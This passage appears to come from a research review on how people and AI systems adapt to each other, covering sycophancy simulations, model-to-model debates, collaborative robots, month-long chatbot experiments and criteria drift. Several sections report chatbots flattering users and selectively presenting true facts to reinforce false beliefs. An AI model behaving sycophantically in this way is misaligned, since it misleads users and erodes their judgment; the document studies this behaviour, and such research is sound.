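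Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π. The spiral rate was close to zero at π = 0, significantly higher at π = 0.1, and 50% at π = 1. For conversations with no time limit, the rates can be calculated directly, and are about 0.8% at π = 0, 3% at π = 0.1 and 30% at π = 0.5.

To check that the loop matters, and not just the false reports, they also simulated a chatbot that makes up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero. Chat logs of delusional users can't provide this comparison, because it requires removing the user's influence on the chatbot while leaving everything else in place.

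They then tried two remedies. The first was a factual chatbot, which could choose what to report but not make anything up. Spirals became less common but still increased with π, because choosing among true facts can still mislead. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A factual sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that opinion, which happens in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds.

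The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The informed user then estimated π as well as whether the claim was true. Her spiral rate was much lower, though still higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot's reports. When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, the factual chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

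If an informed user starts undecided and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, then by probability theory she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the chatbots she considers possible. The rate can be higher for a particular value of π, but spiral rates of 30% or 50% require a user who calculates correctly yet wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial.

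The simulation shows that a delusional spiral doesn't require faulty reasoning, but it can't show how common spirals are. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible values for the strength of the evidence and the number of rounds, and the simulated user has no other source of information. They cite a study that found sycophancy in roughly 50% to 70% of cases across several frontier models, but running the simulation at 0.5 doesn't predict that 30% of users will become deluded. Real people also bring strong prior beliefs, and a higher starting belief in the truth lowered the rate of spirals in the simulation.

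### Conversations with no human present

Researchers can also replace the human with a second language model. If a model drifts in the same direction with or without a person, the person isn't necessary for that drift. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, most conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless strings of symbols.

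Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such tendencies in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Seven models debated copies of themselves, with one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The debates started out alike, but each model's later messages moved into its own region of an embedding space. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions *attractors*, states that conversations tend to settle into.

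They then paired different models, using the debates between copies as a baseline. For example, if the embedding space were a single line, model A might end at 0 when it debates itself, and model B at 10. If A ends at 2 and B at 5 when they debate each other, the gap has shrunk from 10 to 3, a *contraction* of 70%. A has moved 20% of the way to B's usual endpoint and B has moved 50% of the way to A's, so A influenced B more than B influenced A, which a similarity score alone wouldn't show.

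Contraction averaged 23.6% and varied widely. It was 68% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart than usual. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, covering 0.27 of the distance on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it appears in only one of the published pairs, so the figure may depend as much on GPT-4o mini as on GPT-4.1 nano.

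The pull scores can be positive without any influence, because the same self-play endpoint serves as the start of both the model's movement and the line towards its partner. Suppose A's endpoints scatter around (0, 0) and B's endpoint is (4, 0). A's debate with itself happens to end at (0, 3). Its debate with B ends at (0, 0), which is where an average run would end if B had no effect. A has moved by (0, −3), and the line from its starting point to B is (4, −3). The share of that line it has covered is

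(0·4 + (−3)·(−3)) / (4² + 3²) = 9/25 = 0.36.

If A's debate with itself had ended at (0, −3), the score would again have been 0.36. This too is regression to the mean, and it would make models whose endpoints vary a lot look easier to influence. The published scores may include some of this effect. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates between copies of the same model, so they could estimate its size by calculating the pull between two repeats, where no other model is present.

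The analysis of style gives better evidence that one model influenced another. When each model debated a copy of itself, an LLM judge scored Claude Haiku far higher than the others for commenting on the conversation itself (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the next highest). Other models made more of these comments when they debated Claude Haiku, and no other partner produced as large an increase.

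These debates show that a model can bring strong habits into a conversation and that another model may adopt them, but not that a person would. A debate between two copies of a model also doesn't show what the model does "by itself", because each copy is responding to a partner with the same habits, which may exaggerate them.

### What each design gives up

| Design | What it can identify | What it gives up |
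|---|---|---|
| Assigning people to different chatbots | The average effect on people of having one chatbot instead of another | Severe or long-lasting cases, and the person's effect on the chatbot |
| Steering both sides | How the chatbot responds to each push and to the combination | Real users, if a model plays the user |
| One transcript, different partners | How partners differ at one point in the same conversation | What happens next, and anyone with a personal stake in it |
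| A formal user | Whether a proposed loop works under stated assumptions | Any estimate of how often it happens |
| Models only | Which habits persist or spread without a person | Any measurement of people |

Researchers have so far used the designs in the last four rows without putting participants at risk, but only studies using the design in the first row have measured what happens to a person. Cheng and colleagues limited the danger by asking for low-stakes conflicts, so their results may not apply to a divorce or a delusion. Even in a mild quarrel, consent is incomplete, because only the participant agreed to the experiment, and the chatbot might discourage an apology owed to a friend or relative.

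## Mutual adaptation in shared tasks

A shared task gives researchers a success score, which shows whether a change helped. When Dana starts writing in numbered points, the transcript doesn't show whether the habit helps her. If she and an AI system solved a series of mazes together, researchers could count how many they finished.

Researchers can also use the score to tell useful adaptation from mere similarity. Suppose a doctor and an AI system read the same scans, and each catches tumours that the other misses. If the doctor gradually adopts the system's habits, the two will agree more often but catch fewer tumours between them. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person useful to the team. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working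 together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Researchers therefore can't learn much from a team's score until they know how each partner performs without the other.

### A robot that estimates whether its partner will switch

Robotics researchers were studying mutual adaptation long before the current chatbots. Most work on adaptation had studied only one direction, with robots learning tasks from human demonstrations or people training to operate robots. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) tried to combine the two in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*.

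In their task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. HERB can end up facing the door (goal A) or facing away from it (goal B). Goal A works better because HERB's forward-facing sensor can then detect the door, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer goal B. If the person and HERB try to rotate the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

The model assumes that the person follows one plan at a time. When she sees HERB following a different plan, she switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. Nikolaidis and colleagues call α her *adaptability*.

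HERB doesn't know a new partner's adaptability, so it starts by treating five values as equally likely and updates them with Bayes' rule. Each time she keeps her own plan, HERB multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Leaving out a small allowance for random actions, this gives:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
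| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After she refuses once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After she refuses twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |

The average is HERB's estimate of the chance, p, that she will switch at the next step. Whether to push on or yield also depends on what each goal is worth. Suppose goal A is worth 10 and goal B is worth 7, and each step lost to disagreement reduces the value by 10%. Yielding now is worth 7. Pushing once more, then yielding if she still refuses, is worth

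10p + 0.9 · 7 · (1 − p) = 6.3 + 3.7p,

which is more than 7 when p is above 0.19. HERB would push on after one refusal and yield after two. The real planner looks further ahead, but it makes the same trade-off.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who chose rotations by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. They kept only people who began by preferring goal B, and encouraged that preference by describing a starting position that made B look closer. Each person worked with one of three versions of the robot:

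| Version of HERB | Behaviour | People who finished at goal A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always pushes for goal A | 100% |
| Mutually adaptive | Pushes for goal A, but yields to people it estimates won't switch | 57% |
| Cross-trained | Learns the person's preference by swapping roles with her | 26% |

The difference between 57% and 26% is statistically significant (p = .036), but the published test statistic implies that these percentages represent only 13 and 6 people in groups of 23.

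The fixed robot did best at reaching the better goal. Its result was perfect because nobody could finish the task without giving in to it, so the person did all the adapting. But people rated it less trustworthy than the mutually adaptive robot (p = .048), and a fifth of them made negative comments about its behaviour. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. Nikolaidis and colleagues worry that people will stop using a robot they distrust, which is plausible, but a short online task can't show whether they would.

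People trusted the mutually adaptive robot about as much as the cross-trained one. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar results in other tasks, including one where a robot helps the person steering it. Mutual adaptation improved performance there because many people adapted to the robot.

An early version of HERB also made an attribution error. In a pilot with 30 people, its model of the person used only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to her original plan, which HERB had just adopted, the model counted this as her adapting to HERB. Nikolaidis and colleagues fixed this by having the model use three steps.

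Adaptability may be partly a stable trait. In a follow-up with 58 people, those who hadn't adapted while carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a hallway.

In the table task, the researchers decided beforehand that the robot's preferred goal was the better one. This makes it easy to say which adaptation is useful, but many tasks don't have a known better goal. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) treats neither the person's proposals nor the AI's as authoritative.

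### Studies in which both sides adapt

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which at least two parties working together change their behaviour or mental models at the same time. To demonstrate co-adaptation under that definition, a study has to show that each party changed.

Most of the usual measures don't show how each partner changed. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed studies that measured task performance, training time, trust, mental models and mental workload. Some measured *fluency*, or how smoothly the partners work together, which can include how long the person stands idle. A team may get faster because the person learned, because the robot learned, or because both did. Trust ratings record the person's opinion of the robot, which can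 change even if the person keeps working the same way. Samples ranged from one or two people to 170, and one study that developed automatic measures of mutual adaptation for rehabilitation robots had seven participants.

Researchers can instead record who changed what. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) designed a simulated search-and-rescue task for a person and a virtual robot, and looked for recurring behaviours that indicate the two are learning together.

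Two reviews give very different impressions of how common mutual adaptation is. Kumar and colleagues classed about 84% of their papers as two-way, but they had searched for terms such as "mutual adaptation" and made two-way adaptation a condition of entry. Moghaddam and Alipour cast a wider net and coded 50 works on adaptive collaboration:

| Who adapts | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the study covers a single interaction | 23 |
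| The person adapts to the AI | 12 |
| The AI adapts to the person | 8 |
| Both adapt | 7 |

Even the seven are not all experiments with a person and a machine. One is a theory of how AI and whole populations change each other, and another concerns an AI mediator working with groups. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so seven in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field, though it does suggest that evidence of mutual adaptation is scarce.

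### Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment

*Co-Alignment* tries to produce mutual adaptation by training both sides at once, with a method called Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA). A neural network with some built-in noise stands in for the human, so the results don't show that people adapt this way.

In the main task, an AI agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles but sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. The surrogate sees the whole map and guides the agent with a small vocabulary that includes compass directions and the numbers one to four. The agent can reply with requests and proposals. They have 80 steps to reach the goal, and every message carries a small penalty.

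The agent and the surrogate learn a protocol, a convention for which message to send in which situation. The agent's network takes in the state of the task, the agent's uncertainty, its recent errors and the trend in its rewards, then picks a code that sets the probability of each possible message. Training adjusts the choice of codes to improve results. The surrogate keeps its own table of what to send when, and has a 10% chance of updating it after a message from the agent or a hint from an "instructor" network.

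BiCA enforces its KL budget on each side through a penalty during training. If D is the KL divergence between a side's current and original policies, and τ is its budget, the penalty is

λ · max(0, D − τ).

With a budget of 0.10, a policy at 0.08 incurs no penalty and one at 0.15 incurs a penalty of 0.05λ. The weight λ rises while a side is over budget and falls while it is under. Researchers can impose this penalty on a surrogate because they control its training, but with a real person they could limit only what the AI does to influence her.

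BiCA's teams reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 70.3% for one-way adaptation, in which only the agent adapts. They also needed fewer steps (53.8 against 59.7). But the one-way version also lacked a learned protocol, an instructor and a network for translating between the two sides' internal representations. Some or all of the 15-point gap could come from the instructor's hints, for example. A cleaner test would keep every component and freeze only the surrogate.

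*Co-Alignment* also reports a "mutual adaptation rate" of 89.6% for BiCA against 27.2% for the one-way version, and "protocol convergence" of 84.3% against 19.5%. It interprets a high mutual adaptation rate as both agents actively adapting to each other, and high protocol convergence as the two developing a shared protocol, but it gives no formula for either. The 27.2% is also puzzling because the surrogate's behaviour was fixed in the one-way version, so on a plain reading the rate of *mutual* adaptation should have been zero.

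The paper does define a related measure, *mutual predictability*:

MP = 1 − (L_H + L_A) / 2

L_H and L_A are the errors of models trained to predict the surrogate's and the agent's behaviour, scaled so that uniform guessing has an error of 1. Errors of 0.4 and 0.2 would give a predictability score of 0.7. High predictability doesn't require adaptation, though, because a partner that sends "north" every time is perfectly predictable but doesn't help.

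The paper's results for 15 variants of BiCA also cast doubt on the headline success rate of 85.5%. Most variants changed a single setting or component, yet all 15 succeeded only 3% to 16% of the time. Tightening and loosening the budgets both gave rates far below 85.5%, and the paper doesn't explain why. All 15 rates are also multiples of 1/32, which fits 32 test episodes per variant rather than the 500 that the appendix describes.

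### Swapping partners after practice

A *partner-swap test* can show how much of a team's skill lies in the person, in the AI, or in their particular pairing. After a person and an AI have practised together, researchers pair each of them with a new partner and measure how much of the improvement remains. Researchers can also save a copy of the AI before practice and pair the person with it afterwards.

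The invented success rates below come from four training programmes, each averaged over many pairs:

| Pairing | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C | Programme D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New person, new AI | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Practised person, her practised AI | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Practised person, a different new AI | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New person, practised AI | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
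| Practised person, saved copy of her AI | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

All four programmes raise the joint score from 40% to 80%, so the joint score can't distinguish them. In programme A, the person has learned something she can use with any AI, such as how to give clear directions, and the AI's practice added nothing. In programme B, only the AI has learned anything useful, and it works just as well with a stranger.

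In Programme C, the person learned the quirks of one AI, which didn't need to change at all. The last row shows this, because she does equally well with the copy saved before practice. Without that row, the results would look like mutual adaptation, since her skill doesn't carry over to a different AI and the practised AI is no better with a new person.

In programme D, the improvement appears only when the practised person and the practised AI work together. They may have developed a private code, or the AI may have learned the person's habits while she stayed the same. To find out which, researchers can record the directions she gives for some test mazes before practice and later play them to the practised AI. If it succeeds about 80% of the time, the improvement didn't require her to change. This test works only if her directions don't depend on the AI's replies.

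Real results would usually fall between these extremes. If the practised person reached 60% with a different AI, half of the 40-point gain would have transferred. Researchers would also need to check that new people score about 40% with that AI, since it might be better or worse than the one she practised with. The swaps should be short and in random order, because people start learning about a new partner immediately.

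Some evidence indicates that skill can depend on a particular partner. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* studied pairs of people doing delicate physical work and suggests that practice may help each person predict the other's movements.

*Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* used a simpler design to separate a robot's adaptation from a person's. Some participants worked with an adaptive robot and then a non-adaptive one, and others did the reverse. The non-adaptive robot always moved straight towards its goal, so the researchers could attribute improvement during those sessions to the person.

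## Change across sessions, memory and retraining

Two months after the deposit dispute, Dana asks the same chatbot for a letter to a new landlord about a broken heater. The draft is much sterner than the polite one she first got about her deposit. Dana may be writing differently because she has since been through a court case. The product may have stored a note that she likes firm letters. Or the provider may have replaced the model, perhaps without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

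The weights normally stay fixed within one conversation, but over weeks the person, the stored memories and the weights can all change.

Counting rounds also becomes a poor way to measure time across sessions. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two users who each mention signs of poor mental health ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may mean only that the user is exploring the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a serious problem. A drift curve plotted by round could look the same for both users.

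### Separating memory from a new model

Researchers can test the chatbot's side with a *fixed probe*, a message they send in exactly the same words every week, many times over. Because the message never changes, Dana's writing can't affect the result directly. They then vary the memory and the model version separately. Suppose a judge scores the replies for hostility from 0 to 10. In week 0, the model averages 3 with an empty memory. In week 8, the researchers get these invented averages:

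| | Empty memory | Dana's stored memories |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version saved in week 0** | 3 | 5 |
| **Current model version** | 4 | 8 |

The update alone adds 1 point and the memories alone add 2. Together they add 5, so 2 of those points appear only when the new model has Dana's memories. A test of the new model on an empty account would show a rise of 1 point, while Dana's rise is 5.

The top-left score also checks the measurement itself, because the same model given the same input should still average about 3. If it doesn't, the judge may have changed, or the provider may have altered hidden instructions. An LLM judge is also a model that can change, so researchers need to save its version or rescore the old replies with the current judge.

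The probes must not alter the memories. If the researchers send the probes from Dana's account, the product may store them and use them in her next conversation, so the researchers should use a copy of the account or turn off saving.

Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, but for most commercial chatbots, outsiders depend on the provider to keep the old version running. If the old version is unavailable, weekly probes still give some evidence. A sudden jump on every account, including those with no stored memories, suggests that the provider updated the model, while a gradual rise on Dana's account alone suggests that her memories caused the change.

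Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that could help with the record-keeping. It saves every test case a developer labels and compares the model's responses before and after a change to its instructions. Developers could make the same comparison after a model update. But they add new cases as they discover failures, which makes the overall pass rate misleading. A model that passes 45 of 50 cases scores 90%, but the same model scores 75% if the developer adds ten cases that it fails. A comparison over time should therefore use only the cases present at both dates.

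Researchers can't make a copy of Dana, so they need to compare her with other people who live through the same weeks without the chatbot. Suppose hostility towards landlords rises by 1 point among tenants who use the chatbot and by 0.7 points among a randomly chosen group who don't. Rising rents or bad news may explain the 0.7, so the chatbot's estimated effect is about 0.3 points.

Following up with people after they stop using the chatbot can show which changes last. Dana may drop her numbered points within days, but she will probably remember the legal deadline.

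### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that lasted 28 days. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. (They also assigned people to text or to one of two voices, for a separate study.)

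On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick a chatbot, a human or both:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
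| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

After adjustment for starting preference, people in the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end as people in the non-personal group. Their preference for humans also fell significantly more. In the open-ended group, preference for AI rose significantly more than in the non-personal group, but preference for humans did not fall significantly more.

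Every group used ChatGPT daily, so the experiment can't show how a month with ChatGPT differs from a month without it. But the non-personal group's preferences barely moved over the same month, with the same daily routine and surveys, so those factors are unlikely to explain the shift in the other two groups.

Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shift when conversations turn personal, but their figures suggest that the amount of personal talk matters less than this implies. An LLM judge classified 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the open-ended group. Yet the preference for AI rose by 9.5 points in the open-ended group, almost as much as the 11.6 points in the personal group. A few emotional support conversations may be enough to shift preferences, or they may have more effect when people choose to start them.

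The groups also differed on day 1, before they had talked to ChatGPT, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With 981 people in the analysis, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. One possible cause is dropout, since most of the 2,539 people who enrolled left or failed to meet the study's requirements. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group, which had to do so every day. In that case, those who stayed may also have been easier to win over, and adjusting for their first answer wouldn't fully correct for that.

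Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people spent five minutes telling either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The paper describes this as AI use increasing people's willingness to choose AI again. But people had also stated a preference beforehand, and the published counts allow a before-and-after comparison:

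| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and then shifted their preference away from AI. The before-and-after comparison is rough, because the question offered "another participant" before the conversation and "a human stranger" afterwards. It is still needed, because a difference between two groups doesn't show which of them changed.

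In the 28-day study, preference for AI rose from its level before the month began. The last measurement was on day 28, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted. Participants were also asked only whom they would choose, and there is no record of whom they actually turned to.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States who spent at least 15 minutes a day with it, mostly on practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

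The one-day group is a better comparison than people who never gave up AI. Its members had also agreed to stop using AI, installed the extension and started a study about life without it, so those steps can't explain a difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days against one, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
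| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interaction | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change detectably. In daily reports, the gap in the number of social interactions grew over the two weeks.

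When Zhao and colleagues asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. In 7.7% of them, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. This fits Zhao and colleagues' favoured explanation that practical help from a chatbot replaces small exchanges with people.

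The final survey reached 86% of the fourteen-day group but 74% of the one-day group, probably in part because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, deactivation would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out. This corrects only for characteristics they measured, and an effect of 0.10 is small enough that a little remaining bias could matter.

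About 19% of the fourteen-day participants who finished also broke the rules by using AI at least once. The main analysis compares people by assigned group, whether or not they complied, so these violations probably make the estimate slightly too small.

The lower loneliness at follow-up may be an effect of the deactivation that lasted after it ended, or people may have been less lonely because they were still using AI less. People in the fourteen-day group were free to use AI again, but they reported using it less than the one-day group did. Usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups, so both explanations remain possible.

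The effect of stopping AI use doesn't have to be the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who has used a chatbot for recipes for two years may phone her mother when she loses access, but that doesn't prove she called her less when she first signed up. People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, while daily time spent on AI made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. But they couldn't assign people to adopt AI early, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

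In the 28-day study, non-personal conversations barely changed people's preferences, while in the deactivation experiment, people who mostly used AI for practical tasks became less lonely without it. These results are compatible because a person can still prefer to confide in friends while having fewer reasons to talk to them.

Both experiments measured change only in the people. Shi and colleagues also scored the chatbot's messages, but used those scores to predict participants' preferences. Neither experiment tested whether the chatbot changed over the weeks, through memory or an update, so neither can show that a person and a chatbot changed each other.

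### A model trained on biased judgments

People can also change a chatbot's weights if the provider trains the next version on their ratings or conversations. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. The model was a small image classifier, not a chatbot.

They began by showing 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second each. The participants judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so an unbiased person would say "more sad" 50% of the time. Next, Glickman and Sharot trained the model on these 5,000 judgments and tested it on new sets. Finally, 50 new people judged faces alone and then alongside the model:

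| Stage | Judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| The original 50 people | 53.1% |
| The model trained on their judgments | 65.3% |
| 50 new people, before meeting the model | 49.9% |
| The same people with the model, on average | 56.3% |
| The same people with the model, in the last block of trials | 61.4% |

The new participants answered each trial before they saw the model's answer. They had therefore picked up its general lean towards "more sad" from earlier trials, rather than copying its answer to the faces in front of them.

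The model was more biased than the original people because their judgments were inconsistent. If the labels had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them were "more sad", the model's best strategy would be to answer "more sad" every time, since that would match 53% of the labels instead of the 50% it would get by guessing. Glickman and Sharot tried this, and the model called every set "more sad". When they gave the model correct labels with a 3% bias added, its bias stayed at 3%. Human judgments, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these two cases.

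To test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way, the researchers replaced the model with a second group of people who learned from the original judgments. This group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the original group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, did not become significantly more biased.

Two further groups saw the model's answers with a human label or people's answers with an AI label. The rise in "more sad" answers from each group's own baseline, in percentage points, was:

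| | Told the answers came from AI | Told the answers came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers came from the model** | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| **Answers came from people** | 2.5 | 0.9* |

*Not distinguishable from zero.

These four averages let researchers separate the effect of the model's answers from the effect of believing they came from AI. The model's answers added 3 to 4 points, whichever label they carried. The AI label added about 2 points, and its effect grew over the trials but was not statistically significant when averaged across all of them. The label mattered more for whether people immediately changed their answer. When the other answer disagreed with theirs, people switched about a third of the time if they thought it came from AI, and 11% to 17% of the time if they thought it came from a person.

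Attribution is easier in Glickman and Sharot's experiment than in a live conversation because influence could run in only one direction at each stage. The original participants had finished before the model existed, and the model was complete before the new participants met it, so nothing they did could change it. The new participants' baseline shows how they judged without the model, and the faces have a correct average that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Dana's conversation, the chatbot's stern draft is partly a response to her last message, so researchers have to use a regression afterwards to separate her influence on the chatbot from its influence on her.

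Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones, but they didn't train a second model on the new participants' answers to see whether the bias kept growing. The size of the amplification also may not carry over to chatbots, since this model learned the task solely from 5,000 noisy labels.

In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased and an accurate one made them more accurate, by about the same amount from their starting point. Yet participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Users' own reports are therefore an unreliable measure of how much a chatbot has changed them.

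### When people's standards change

Most chatbot replies can't be checked against a correct answer such as the average of twelve faces. Researchers often measure the quality of replies by how often people approve of them, but people's standards can change as they read more replies, which is called *criteria drift*.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's grading criteria as they grade outputs, after a study of nine developers. They graded outputs from GPT-3.5, mostly for a task in which the model picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in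 which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Suppose a developer grades 100 outputs, each listing three items. All three items are proper nouns in 60 of the outputs, two are in 25, and one or none is in 15. She approves only lists with three proper nouns, so her approval rate is 60%. Two months later she grades 100 new outputs from the same frozen model, with the same mix of lists, but now she accepts any list with at least two proper nouns. Her approval rate rises to 85%, and a chart of approval over time would show a large improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

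Re-rating reveals what happened. The developer grades the original 100 outputs again, mixed in with the new ones and without seeing her old grades. If she now approves 85 of them, the whole rise comes from her standard. Suppose instead that the provider had updated the model and she approved 90% of the new outputs. With the old outputs at 85%, the rise divides into

90 − 60 = (85 − 60) + (90 − 85),

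which is 25 points for the change in her standard and 5 points for the change in the outputs, judged by her new standard. Judged by her old standard, the improvement might be larger or smaller. She can't grade the new outputs as she would have two months ago, but if she wrote down the old rule, someone else can apply it.

The old outputs should be a random sample. If she re-rates only the ones she rejected, some will pass because her grading varies from day to day. It also matters that her old grades are hidden. One developer in the study twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, rather than because it seemed bad. In a re-rating test, that habit would hide the drift.

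The change in standard isn't necessarily a mistake. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some tasks, people form a standard for success only as they look at possible results. A developer who has read 100 lists may have learned that one odd item does no harm, or she may have got used to bad lists. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether criteria drift is a genuine change in standards or only a response to the particular outputs people have seen. Researchers could test this by having one group grade mostly good outputs and another mostly bad ones for a few weeks, then having both grade the same set. If the groups grade that set differently, their standards depend partly on what they have been reading.

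People can also rate equally good replies differently. In the five-minute conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, an LLM judge rated the AI as equally empathic towards people who had asked for an AI and people who had wanted a human. But those who had asked for an AI rated it as more empathic. If more people come to prefer AI for emotional support, as they did over the 28 days, its ratings could rise even if its replies don't improve.

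*Who Validates the Validators?* warns that any change to a model can set off new criteria drift, because people's criteria for judging outputs depend on the outputs they see. After a model update, the outputs and the criteria may therefore start to change at the same time, which makes the two changes harder to separate. Developers therefore need to save a sample of old outputs before the update.

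According to Mitchell and colleagues, most current metrics and training methods for language models assume that people's preferences are fixed. They propose measuring users' behaviour and wellbeing over long periods and feeding those measurements back into training. If a company used long-term approval ratings for this and never had anyone re-rate old outputs, it could reward a model for lowering its users' standards.
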